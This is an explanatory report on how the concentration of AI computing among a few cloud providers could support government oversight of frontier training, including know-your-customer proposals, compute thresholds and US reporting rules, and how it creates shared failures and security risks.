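# Cloud concentration as a checkpoint for AI oversight and a source of shared failures

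## Why frontier AI depends on a few providers of computing power

A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and software services from its own data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest. Their customers include banks, hospitals, government departments and several of the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent nearly all the hardware on which they train and run those models, mostly from a handful of suppliers.

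Writers on AI policy hope that a government could learn who is training a powerful model by asking only a few cloud providers. They also worry that, with so much running on these providers' machines, a single fault, attack or business decision could disable many services at once. How far either view is right depends on how clouds work and who rents what from whom.

### What a cloud provider sells

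Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, comes from large numbers of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A large AI developer may rent a whole cluster of chips on a contract lasting years. A smaller firm rents virtual machines, which start on request and cost money only while they run. Many customers instead buy a finished service, such as a database or access to an AI model, and the provider runs the machines. The more work a customer hands over, the more of the provider's software must work for the customer's own service to run.

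Providers group their data centres into regions, each a cluster of sites in one area, such as London or northern Virginia. A region contains several availability zones. Each zone has its own buildings, power and cooling, and the provider designs it to fail independently of the others. Customers can protect a service against a fire in one building by keeping copies in two zones. Protecting it against the loss of a whole region requires copies in two regions, which costs more because the customer must synchronise data over long distances and pay for spare machines while they sit idle.

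Failover means moving work to that spare capacity when the original equipment fails. It requires both the capacity and a system that detects the failure and moves the work. That system is often part of the control plane, the software that starts, stops, configures and tracks computing resources, as distinct from the machines that do the work. If the control plane breaks, machines that are already running may continue to work, but nobody can start new ones, which failover often requires. The main weakness in the idea of independent zones is that the same software may control every zone in a region. Separate buildings with separate power protect customers against fire and flood, but not against a fault in that shared software.

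Spare AI chips are also scarce. A shop whose website fails can usually find a few ordinary servers elsewhere within minutes, but a developer that loses a cluster of a hundred thousand AI chips probably can't find another one available.

### Training a model and running it for users

To train a model, a developer passes enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers for weeks or months. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic steps, or training operations (FLOP), and many legal thresholds use this count. A frontier training run is one at or near the limit of current capability. The developer then runs the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but users request a great many answers at all hours, and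 the developer can spread this work over many sites.

Most proposals for oversight through compute concern training, because training produces new and possibly dangerous models. Outages matter mostly for inference, because users notice immediately when it stops. If a training run stops, the developer loses some time and money but can restart it from a saved copy.

Overseeing frontier training is difficult because the same chips are used to train models and to serve users. A provider that has leased a customer a very large number of chips would still need to know how the customer is using them to tell whether a frontier training run is under way. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. In 2024 a higher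 share went to research and development, but most of that was used for experiments rather than final training runs.

### How few is a few?

The scale of spending on compute largely explains why there are so few suppliers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's commitments for future compute and infrastructure total between $542 billion and $567 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), an article on the prospectus for the company's public share offering. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". The firms best placed to build at this scale had already spent years building data centres for other purposes.

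Three companies receive most of the money businesses spend on cloud infrastructure. Worldwide spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon took 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a combined 61%, according to figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and China's Alibaba had 4% each, and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year, had 3%. Anthropic, Salesforce and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, had 2% each. The three leaders' combined share was 61% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, according to *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025). Their share in 2026 was therefore the same as in 2023, although the market had grown to about two and a half times the size.

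Sales are only a rough guide to who controls AI, because they cover every kind of cloud service and the ranking includes Anthropic, which rents nearly all its hardware from other companies. Chip ownership is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

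These estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI bases them on chip sales, company filings and analysts' reports, and converts every chip into H100 equivalents by its top rated speed, which may differ from its speed on real work. The count leaves out chips smuggled into China, which may be numerous, though probably not the millions needed to close the gap. It also ends in December 2025, before a year of very heavy building. Still, the 71% figure seems unlikely to be so wrong that the market is actually dispersed.

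Many of the AI chips that cloud providers own are not used for frontier AI. Epoch AI's middle estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If Google's 5 million are a quarter of the world's stock, the five were using about a third of it. The rest served advertising systems, smaller AI firms and various cloud customers. For now, a provider trying to find frontier training runs among its customers has to look for them on a minority of the chips. Epoch AI expects the top developers' share to grow and possibly to become much larger within a few years.

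### Who supplies whom

Of the five developers, OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing power, while Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI work mostly on hardware that they or their parent companies own. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's use, with 90% intervals in brackets, and the suppliers identified in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and later reports.

| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | Where it comes from |
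| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented, primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; also a large contract with Amazon |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google's own data centres |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented, primarily from Amazon and Google; also from Microsoft and SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly Meta's own; Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave |
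| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own; SpaceX also rents capacity out |

OpenAI's contracts for computing power are concentrated among three providers. Mark Moerdler, a Bernstein analyst, put its agreement with Oracle at about $300 billion, with Microsoft at $250 billion and with Amazon at $138 billion, most of them lasting five to eight years, as 杨 (2026) reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. A fourth agreement, with CoreWeave, is worth up to $22.4 billion. On those figures, the three largest contracts account for about 97% of the total value of the four, although delays and cancellations could shrink any of them. Contracts this long also make a developer slow to leave a provider. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how rented chips stay in a developer's fleet for years while new ones arrive.

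Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, and sells Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It therefore relies on cloud companies both to build Claude and to sell it. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through Amazon and Google. Sales through its cloud partners made up 48% in the first nine months of 2026. A fault at one of these platforms can therefore cut paying customers off from Claude even if the machines running the model still work.

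The division between companies that rent computing power and companies that own it is becoming less clear. SpaceX trains its Grok models in its own data centre and also leases capacity to Anthropic, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). "Compute provider" is therefore a more useful term than "cloud provider", because it covers any firm that supplies compute to an AI developer, including a specialist like CoreWeave or a rival developer that leases out capacity.

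Companies that rent computing power are looking beyond the big clouds. OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a company of the Japanese investor SoftBank, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 came to 1.9 gigawatts. In November 2026 TensorWave, a specialist AI cloud that is not in Haranas's ranking, agreed to supply OpenAI with a further 457 megawatts over six years, according to Dina (2026) in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. Anthropic has a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially standing up its own data centres. However, outside partners will find the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. An overseer could therefore still ask another company what goes on in the building, but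 that company may be a landlord with much less experience than Amazon of watching what its tenants run.

Nobody outside these companies can trace all the ties between them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with all the filings its suppliers, investors and hosts made to the American securities regulator in 2026. The newsletter counted eighteen ties, and both sides named each other in only four. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, but its prospectus does not mention the company. Securities law requires firms to disclose what matters to investors, so a regulator that wanted a register of where each firm does its computing would have to require one.

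### The case for oversight: watching and cutting off

The hope that cloud concentration can aid AI oversight usually rests on a theory from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Writing about finance and the internet, they argued that global networks look decentralised but tend to grow hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where everyone else is already connected. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. The state can also shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

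Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States Treasury obtained SWIFT records and used them to trace the financing of terrorism. In 2012, under European law and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran's foreign trade suffered badly. Farrell and Newman add that the state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies capable of using it.

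The claim is that compute providers are an oversight chokepoint for frontier AI. Frontier training has to take place in a small number of data centres, so whoever has authority over their owners can learn who is training what and stop it if necessary. The analogy with SWIFT is good on geography, because five American companies own most of the chips, but it is weaker in two other respects.

Compute providers see less of what their customers are doing than payment networks do. A payment message includes the payer, the payee and the amount in a standard format, because the system could not work otherwise. A compute provider knows who signed the contract, how many chips the customer has and how much power they draw. It doesn't need to know what the chips are calculating, and many customers pay for assurances that it won't look. Oversight proposals therefore tend to be know-your-customer schemes,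 which would require providers to verify customers' identities and report certain activity, as banks must.

The other weakness is that some developers are largely their own providers. In the table, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together account for about half of the compute that the five developers use, and they work mostly in data centres belonging to their own corporate families. A government can question Google about Google, but a separate company would have its own records and less reason to distort the answer. Small suppliers are a related problem, because a developer that wants to escape notice needs only one supplier that doesn't report. A scheme that covers the three largest clouds but misses small suppliers such as TensorWave would mainly detect developers that weren't trying to hide.

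Cloud providers, as well as governments, could use the hub. Anthropic warned investors, as Forlini reported, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its business that could help them compete with it, and that they might "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. The first risk is a commercial form of the panopticon effect, and the second is a commercial form of the chokepoint effect. These firms are at once Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and rivals, so any oversight exercised through them would depend on companies with their own interests.

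### The case for worry: failures that come together

Engineers protect a service by keeping a backup ready. This works very well if the two fail independently, meaning that an outage in one doesn't make an outage in the other more likely. Suppose each is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. Both would then be down together for 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime has a shared cause, perhaps because both use the same login system or draw power from the same substation. Each service is still down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. But the shared cause takes both down together for a tenth of that time, so the time with both down rises to about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times as long as before.

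Correlated failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent, usually because they share a cause. If two services are each down a fraction *p* of the time, and a share *s* of that downtime is common to both, they are down together for roughly *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)² of the time. The first term is downtime from the shared cause, and it is larger than the second, which is downtime from separate faults that happen to coincide, whenever *s* is greater than *p*. With *p* at 0.1%, a shared cause behind just 1% of each service's downtime raises the joint outage from 32 seconds a year to nearly six minutes. For reliable services, then, almost any overlap matters more than coincidence, and a customer who pays for a backup without knowing what it has in common with the original may be getting little protection for the money.

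According to the shared-failure claim, concentration in cloud computing creates this kind of overlap among AI services and among everything else that runs on the same providers. The largest suppliers matter most for shared failures, whereas a reporting scheme can fail because of even the smallest supplier.

A serious argument for concentration is that a large provider may well fail less often than its customers' own equipment would, because Amazon or Google can afford better engineers, more generators and more spare parts than a hospital or a medium-sized bank. In an invented example, a hundred firms each run their own servers, which are down 0.3% of the time, or about 26 hours a year, for unrelated reasons. If they all move to one provider that is down 0.1% of the time, each firm's downtime falls to just under nine hours a year, but all hundred are now down at the same time. Before the move,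 even ten of them failing at once was too unlikely to be worth planning for.

The same decision improved average reliability and made the worst case far worse. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the customers of the hundred firms do during an outage. If one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can go to the next hospital, but if every hospital in the city fails at once, they have nowhere to go. An hour of that does far more harm than a hundred separate hour-long outages at individual hospitals spread over the year. This extra harm doesn't appear in any single hospital's figures, so no hospital has much reason to pay to avoid it.

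AI developers can try to reduce their dependence on any one supplier by spreading their work across several. Forlini describes a software layer that Anthropic has built to allocate its workloads across several clouds and several makes of chip. The layer should help when a supplier fails, but all of Anthropic's work now relies on it.

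## The proposal that cloud providers identify and report frontier AI developers

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the United States government require a know-your-customer scheme for compute providers whose customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. They based its details on the rules that American banks follow.

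Egan and Heim made the proposal partly to address a gap in export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a ban on renting because they expected it to push customers towards suppliers outside American control. They also thought that renting gave the government more precise control than selling, because a provider knows how much a customer has used and can cut off access at any moment, while nobody can recall an exported chip. Their other reason was safety, since officials would learn early about anyone preparing an unusually large training run.

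### From the threshold to the report

The scheme would apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Providers can estimate this number from records they already keep, because they bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour) and know how fast each chip runs. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models of 2023. Few models had reached that threshold, and since GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, any developer affected could afford the paperwork. Officials would review the threshold regularly and might lower it if developers learned to build equally capable models with less compute, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

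A company that wants thousands of linked chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider can check its identity before supplying anything. Egan and Heim proposed warning customers whose use grows gradually when they reach 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few such cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or far more.

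In the identity check, the provider would collect the company's registration, address, tax number, directors and board members, along with the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of its key staff and beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or controls it in practice, perhaps through a chain of shell companies. The provider would check these details against official registries, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and find out whether the customer planned to sublet any of it. It would then monitor usage, and reassess the risk if a customer had said it was serving users but its usage looked like model training.

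Egan and Heim would have the provider keep a record of every above-threshold customer it accepted or refused, but report to the government only those who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by officials. The profile might include names on sanctions lists, close ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day had needed. American banks, by comparison, must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, however respectable the customer. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a well-known American company could train a frontier model without being reported, unless officials wrote the profile to include it, even though the scheme is meant partly to tell the government who is working at the frontier. Egan and Heim later returned to the subject with six colleagues in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues,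 2024), which suggested that regulators might require a report whenever a customer undertakes a large training run.

A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme. It could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access, fine providers that broke the rules, and make its own spot checks. If the government later required developers to follow certain safety practices, providers could ask for confirmation that they did so before supplying the chips. Egan and Heim thought the president could start the scheme by executive order, perhaps building on a 2021 order about identifying cloud customers, which later led to a draft rule.

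They drew a warning about enforcement from banking. American regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but some customers began evading them by "structuring" their money, or splitting a large sum into transactions too small to report. A developer could similarly split a training run into parts too small to report.

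### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles a compute provider could take on: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. A provider could take on only some of them, and some are much harder than others.

As a record keeper, the provider stores information its business already produces about who the customer is, what hardware it rented and for how long. Officials could use these records to trace a model to its makers after an accident, or to track changes in compute use across the industry. No one needs to examine a particular customer's records until there is a reason to do so.

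A provider acting as a verifier compares what a developer declares with how the chips are behaving. If a developer says it is training several small models rather than one large one, and the chips' behavior doesn't match, the provider asks for an explanation. The provider may also confirm the customer's identity or, before supplying compute for a large training run, check that the developer has notified the government.

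An enforcer denies, reduces or cuts off a customer's compute. Providers already do this to customers who break their terms of service, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military customer in 2025. But they have no rules for when to stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous. They can also act only on accounts, because they can't single out one dangerous model and switch it off without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues would keep enforcement separate from verification. A government may want a customer cut off because of intelligence the provider never had, while a discrepancy the provider finds may call for a milder response.

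The securer protects the customer's models and methods from theft. The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the finished model without paying to train it. Knowing who trained a model is also of limited use if someone else has stolen a copy.

### The stolen Microsoft key

A large provider can afford guards, cameras, firewalls and staff who install security updates promptly, and can spread the cost over thousands of customers. Heim and colleagues judge that these measures, combined with good practice by the customer, are enough against most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers, who are the most likely to steal a frontier model.

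In 2023 a group of this kind broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry security experts, investigated the breach and linked the group to China in its 2024 report. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the digital passes that prove a user has logged in to a consumer account, so it could make passes of its own. A separate flaw meant that these passes also opened the mailboxes of businesses and governments. The intruders got into accounts at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They also read the mail of the Commerce Secretary, whose department would have run Egan and Heim's scheme.

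The Board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. It had stopped replacing its old consumer keys in 2021, after replacing them manually led to a major outage, and this precaution against outages made an intrusion more likely. State Department staff discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that the department paid extra for. Microsoft could not determine how the group got the key.

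The 22 organisations would not necessarily have been safer with their own mail servers, and many would probably have been easier targets. But the group would have had to break into each one separately, whereas at Microsoft one key was enough. The hundred firms that moved to a single provider made the same tradeoff, accepting shared failures in return for fewer of them. The tradeoff may be worse for frontier AI, because a state will spend far more on a break-in that could yield the work of several developers at once.

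The Board also found that other large providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Large providers can afford good security, but someone still has to require it. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators set stricter security standards for any provider able to host frontier training. The Microsoft case is a good argument for inspecting providers against those standards as well as publishing them.

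### What a provider can see

The table lists the main evidence that Heim and colleagues think a provider could use without reading a customer's code or data. Providers already collect much of it for billing and maintenance.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How easily a customer could disguise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and type of chips, and how they are linked | Tens of thousands of chips with fast links suggest large-scale training | Hardly at all |
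| Chip-hours billed | An upper limit on the operations the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working; may help to separate training from serving users | Possible, but costly |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines are working on the same job, and what kind of job it is | Possible, but often costly |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Whether machines elsewhere are taking part; training needs little contact with the internet | Possible |
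| Activity of each chip's processor and memory | Usually steady in training and variable when serving users | Possible, but costly |

A provider can't see what data the customer is training on, how the model is designed, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Some providers even sell services that use confidential computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look. The same technology might eventually help an overseer. A protected part of the chip could certify one fact about a job, such as that the developer had run a required test, and keep everything else hidden. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully proved the technique in commercial use.

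A provider can see a customer's billing records but not its code, so it can tell only with some probability whether the customer is training a model or running one. Researchers have tried to answer this and similar questions by training a program to recognise the patterns in the table. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, such a program used records of more than 3,000 jobs to identify, with 95% accuracy, which of ten kinds of AI model a job involved. However, the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs are much messier.

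Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are frontier training runs, and the program classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so roughly five flags in six will be false. A provider can easily call sixty customers but would be much less willing to report them all to the government, which is why Heim and colleagues combine the program with customers' own declarations and follow-up questions.

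A classifier built to recognise older training runs will probably miss more training runs as developers put more of their training into reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, the model produces many answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Much of that work looks like serving users, because the chips are doing nearly the same thing.

### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Some arithmetic shows how visible a frontier training run is. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, a common figure in American rules and proposals, on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about the speed of an Nvidia H100 in a number format often used for training. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their rated speed:

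10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

Performing 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips takes 694 hours, or 29 days. Heim and colleagues give a larger estimate of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but that would yield about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. About 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10²⁶ in the same time at the same utilisation.

A provider would find it very hard to overlook such a job. At an illustrative price of $2 a chip-hour, it would cost $139 million. If the chips drew power at the same rate as OpenAI's fleet did at the end of 2025, the cluster would need about 110 megawatts. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, with a threshold of 10²⁶, the first warning would come after two weeks and the second after 23 days, but in practice the provider would have known about the job since the sales negotiation.

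If the developer divides the same work equally among three providers, each sees 23 million chip-hours, a third of the threshold, so none issues even the 50% warning. Anthropic already spreads its work over several clouds for ordinary commercial reasons, so each of its suppliers sees only part of it. Somebody therefore has to add the figures together, which requires knowing that the three customers are the same company and converting hours on different chips into a common unit.

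Providers could exchange customer information directly, but American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. It seems simpler for each provider to send its totals to the government and let officials add them up. However, this would require routine reports on every large customer, and Egan and Heim asked only for reports on suspicious ones.

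A developer could divide a run more subtly by training with one provider for two weeks, saving the half-finished model and continuing with another. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer using 100,000 chips at this pace would reach 10²⁶ operations within a month, even if it finished the run with another provider.

Their other defence against splitting depends on where officials set the threshold. If it is just above the compute used for today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to spread a run of 10²⁷ operations over more than ten providers to stay below 10²⁶ at each. Few companies can supply that many chips, and training across separate sites is slower because the chips must constantly exchange results. This argument is persuasive for a run of 10²⁷, but a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶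 could stay below the threshold with only two providers, although both would issue the 50% warning. Splitting a run across several sites of a single provider is a much smaller problem, since the provider has all the records.

Combined totals are less informative about the largest developers. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.19 million H100s, would use 69 million chip-hours in about two and a half days. The company's total would pass the threshold repeatedly, whether it was training one huge model, running thousands of experiments or answering users' questions. Officials could use the records to spot an unknown company that had suddenly rented 100,000 chips, but they would learn much less about a developer already known to be at the frontier. They would need a verifier to find out how that developer was using its chips.

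### Developers that own their chips, and providers that own shares

No outside provider would notice a training run that Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI carried out in its own group's data centres. Egan and Heim thought it might be desirable to cover in-house computing but left the details to later research. Heim and colleagues include it, so that a company can't escape the rules by calling its use internal. They recognise that a company reporting on itself has good reason to be lenient, and suggest direct inspections, whistleblower schemes and the special supervision that regulators apply when a corporation runs its own bank. They also favour a register of chip sales. With Nvidia's delivery records, an inspector would know how many chips a company should be able to account for. Google designs its own TPUs, so the inspector would need records from the factories that make them.

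Most of these remedies require someone to inspect the developer's internal operations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company divides its compute and said it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that every developer log all its compute by type of work. Dean and Larsen think a basic log would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

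Their purpose is to slow AI development by limiting how much compute goes into making models more capable. A 6% error may be acceptable for that, but it is far too large for finding a single training run. A fleet the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025 provides about 10.4 billion chip-hours a year. If the error is a share of the total, it would be about 625 million chip-hours, enough for nine training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

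Even an outside cloud provider may not be independent, because some providers own part of the developers they supply. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI's reorganised business. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose money both as a supplier and as a shareholder. Heim and colleagues warn that such ties create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They recommend outside scrutiny, rules to keep providers independent enough of their customers, and perhaps licences that a dishonest provider could lose. They would also consider using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

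When a provider owns shares in the developer it reports on, leniency is probably a greater danger than outright falsification. A listed company that concealed 69 million chip-hours would also have to conceal the revenue from its auditors, and the developer's own accounts would have to agree. The provider has more freedom in deciding whether a customer's explanation is good enough or an odd pattern deserves a report. Requiring providers to report simple totals for every large customer would therefore be safer than letting them decide who looks risky.

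### When a frontier model needs less compute

The proposal assumes that a dangerous model takes an enormous amount of computing to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often considerably fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that a rule based on 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models.

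In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger. But many later models became far more capable while staying below that threshold.

The news worried people who had planned international agreements around monitoring large clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, noted that the figures include reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, and asked whether unmonitored clusters might soon be big enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed that a developer with the latest methods would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Claude Fable 5.0, and more to match its successor. If so, a threshold of 10²⁶ would still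 catch attempts to match the best models, but only barely, and not for long if algorithms keep improving.

Egan and Heim foresaw the problem in 2023, so they wanted a threshold that officials could lower. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible, although outsiders can't easily check the efficiency claim.

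A lower threshold would cover more firms. Using the earlier example's assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips, and costs $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Many more companies can afford that, and many more providers can supply the chips, including small specialist clouds that have never had a compliance department. Each further reduction brings in more firms, until the scheme loses the advantage of dealing with only a few.

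One way round this is to identify developers by their total use of compute instead of by single training runs. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that computing cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A provider could recognize a customer that large even if its individual runs were small. Officials could set a high threshold for total spending and then ask the few companies above it about every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This would work well for today's leading developers but would miss a small group that had learned or stolen their methods and needed only 10,000 chips to use them.

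Others would rather measure the models themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a complete system would need other measures. A compute provider can't check any of these measures from its billing records and network traffic, because finding out how good a model is requires running it.

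## United States attempts to make cloud reporting law

Egan and Heim thought a president could start their scheme by executive order, and between 2021 and 2023 two presidents signed orders that covered parts of it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, but it never issued a final version. A different rule, in force since November 2026, restricts how much computing power that data centres abroad can supply to Chinese companies, but it uses export licences rather than reports of training runs.

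### From hackers to AI models

On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Donald Trump signed an order aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers. Many saw it as a response to a recent hacking campaign that reached government agencies through infected SolarWinds software, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021). A hacker could rent a server, attack from it and move to another before investigators had traced the first. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which did not mention AI, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records on them. The secretary would also be able to ban or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or by customers in particular countries.

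The reporting rule covered only foreign customers because it was based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The act gives no similar power over an American company that rents computers from another American company.

The 180 days ran out in July 2021. Commerce asked the public for advice that September, but had still proposed nothing when President Joe Biden signed a much broader order on AI on October 30, 2023. The order required companies developing models with more than 10²⁶ training operations to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Cloud providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large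 models with possible uses in hacking.

Until officials chose a better definition, a large cluster meant one capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, the same number as in the earlier example, where the cluster completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

Under this arrangement, American developers would report on themselves and cloud providers would report on foreign developers, so hardly any developer would have faced both. Only the requirement to report computing clusters offered a check on what American developers said, and it covered chips that Google or Meta owned as well as chips that OpenAI rented. The cluster and developer requirements both rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from domestic industry. Commerce proposed in September 2024 to turn these two requirements into a quarterly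 survey, but had not finished that rule either when Biden left office.

### Who would have checked whom

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, published the draft rule on cloud providers as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule combined the identity checks of 2021 with the AI reports of 2023. It applied to American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes as remote access to servers, storage and networking. It counted American resellers as providers, but not the foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

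Providers would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. They would have to verify only the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. They could choose their own methods as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify to the department each year that their procedures were up to date.

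Many foreign customers buy through a reseller in their own country. The provider would have to make each foreign reseller run the same checks, and would have 30 days to drop any that failed to correct a known problem.

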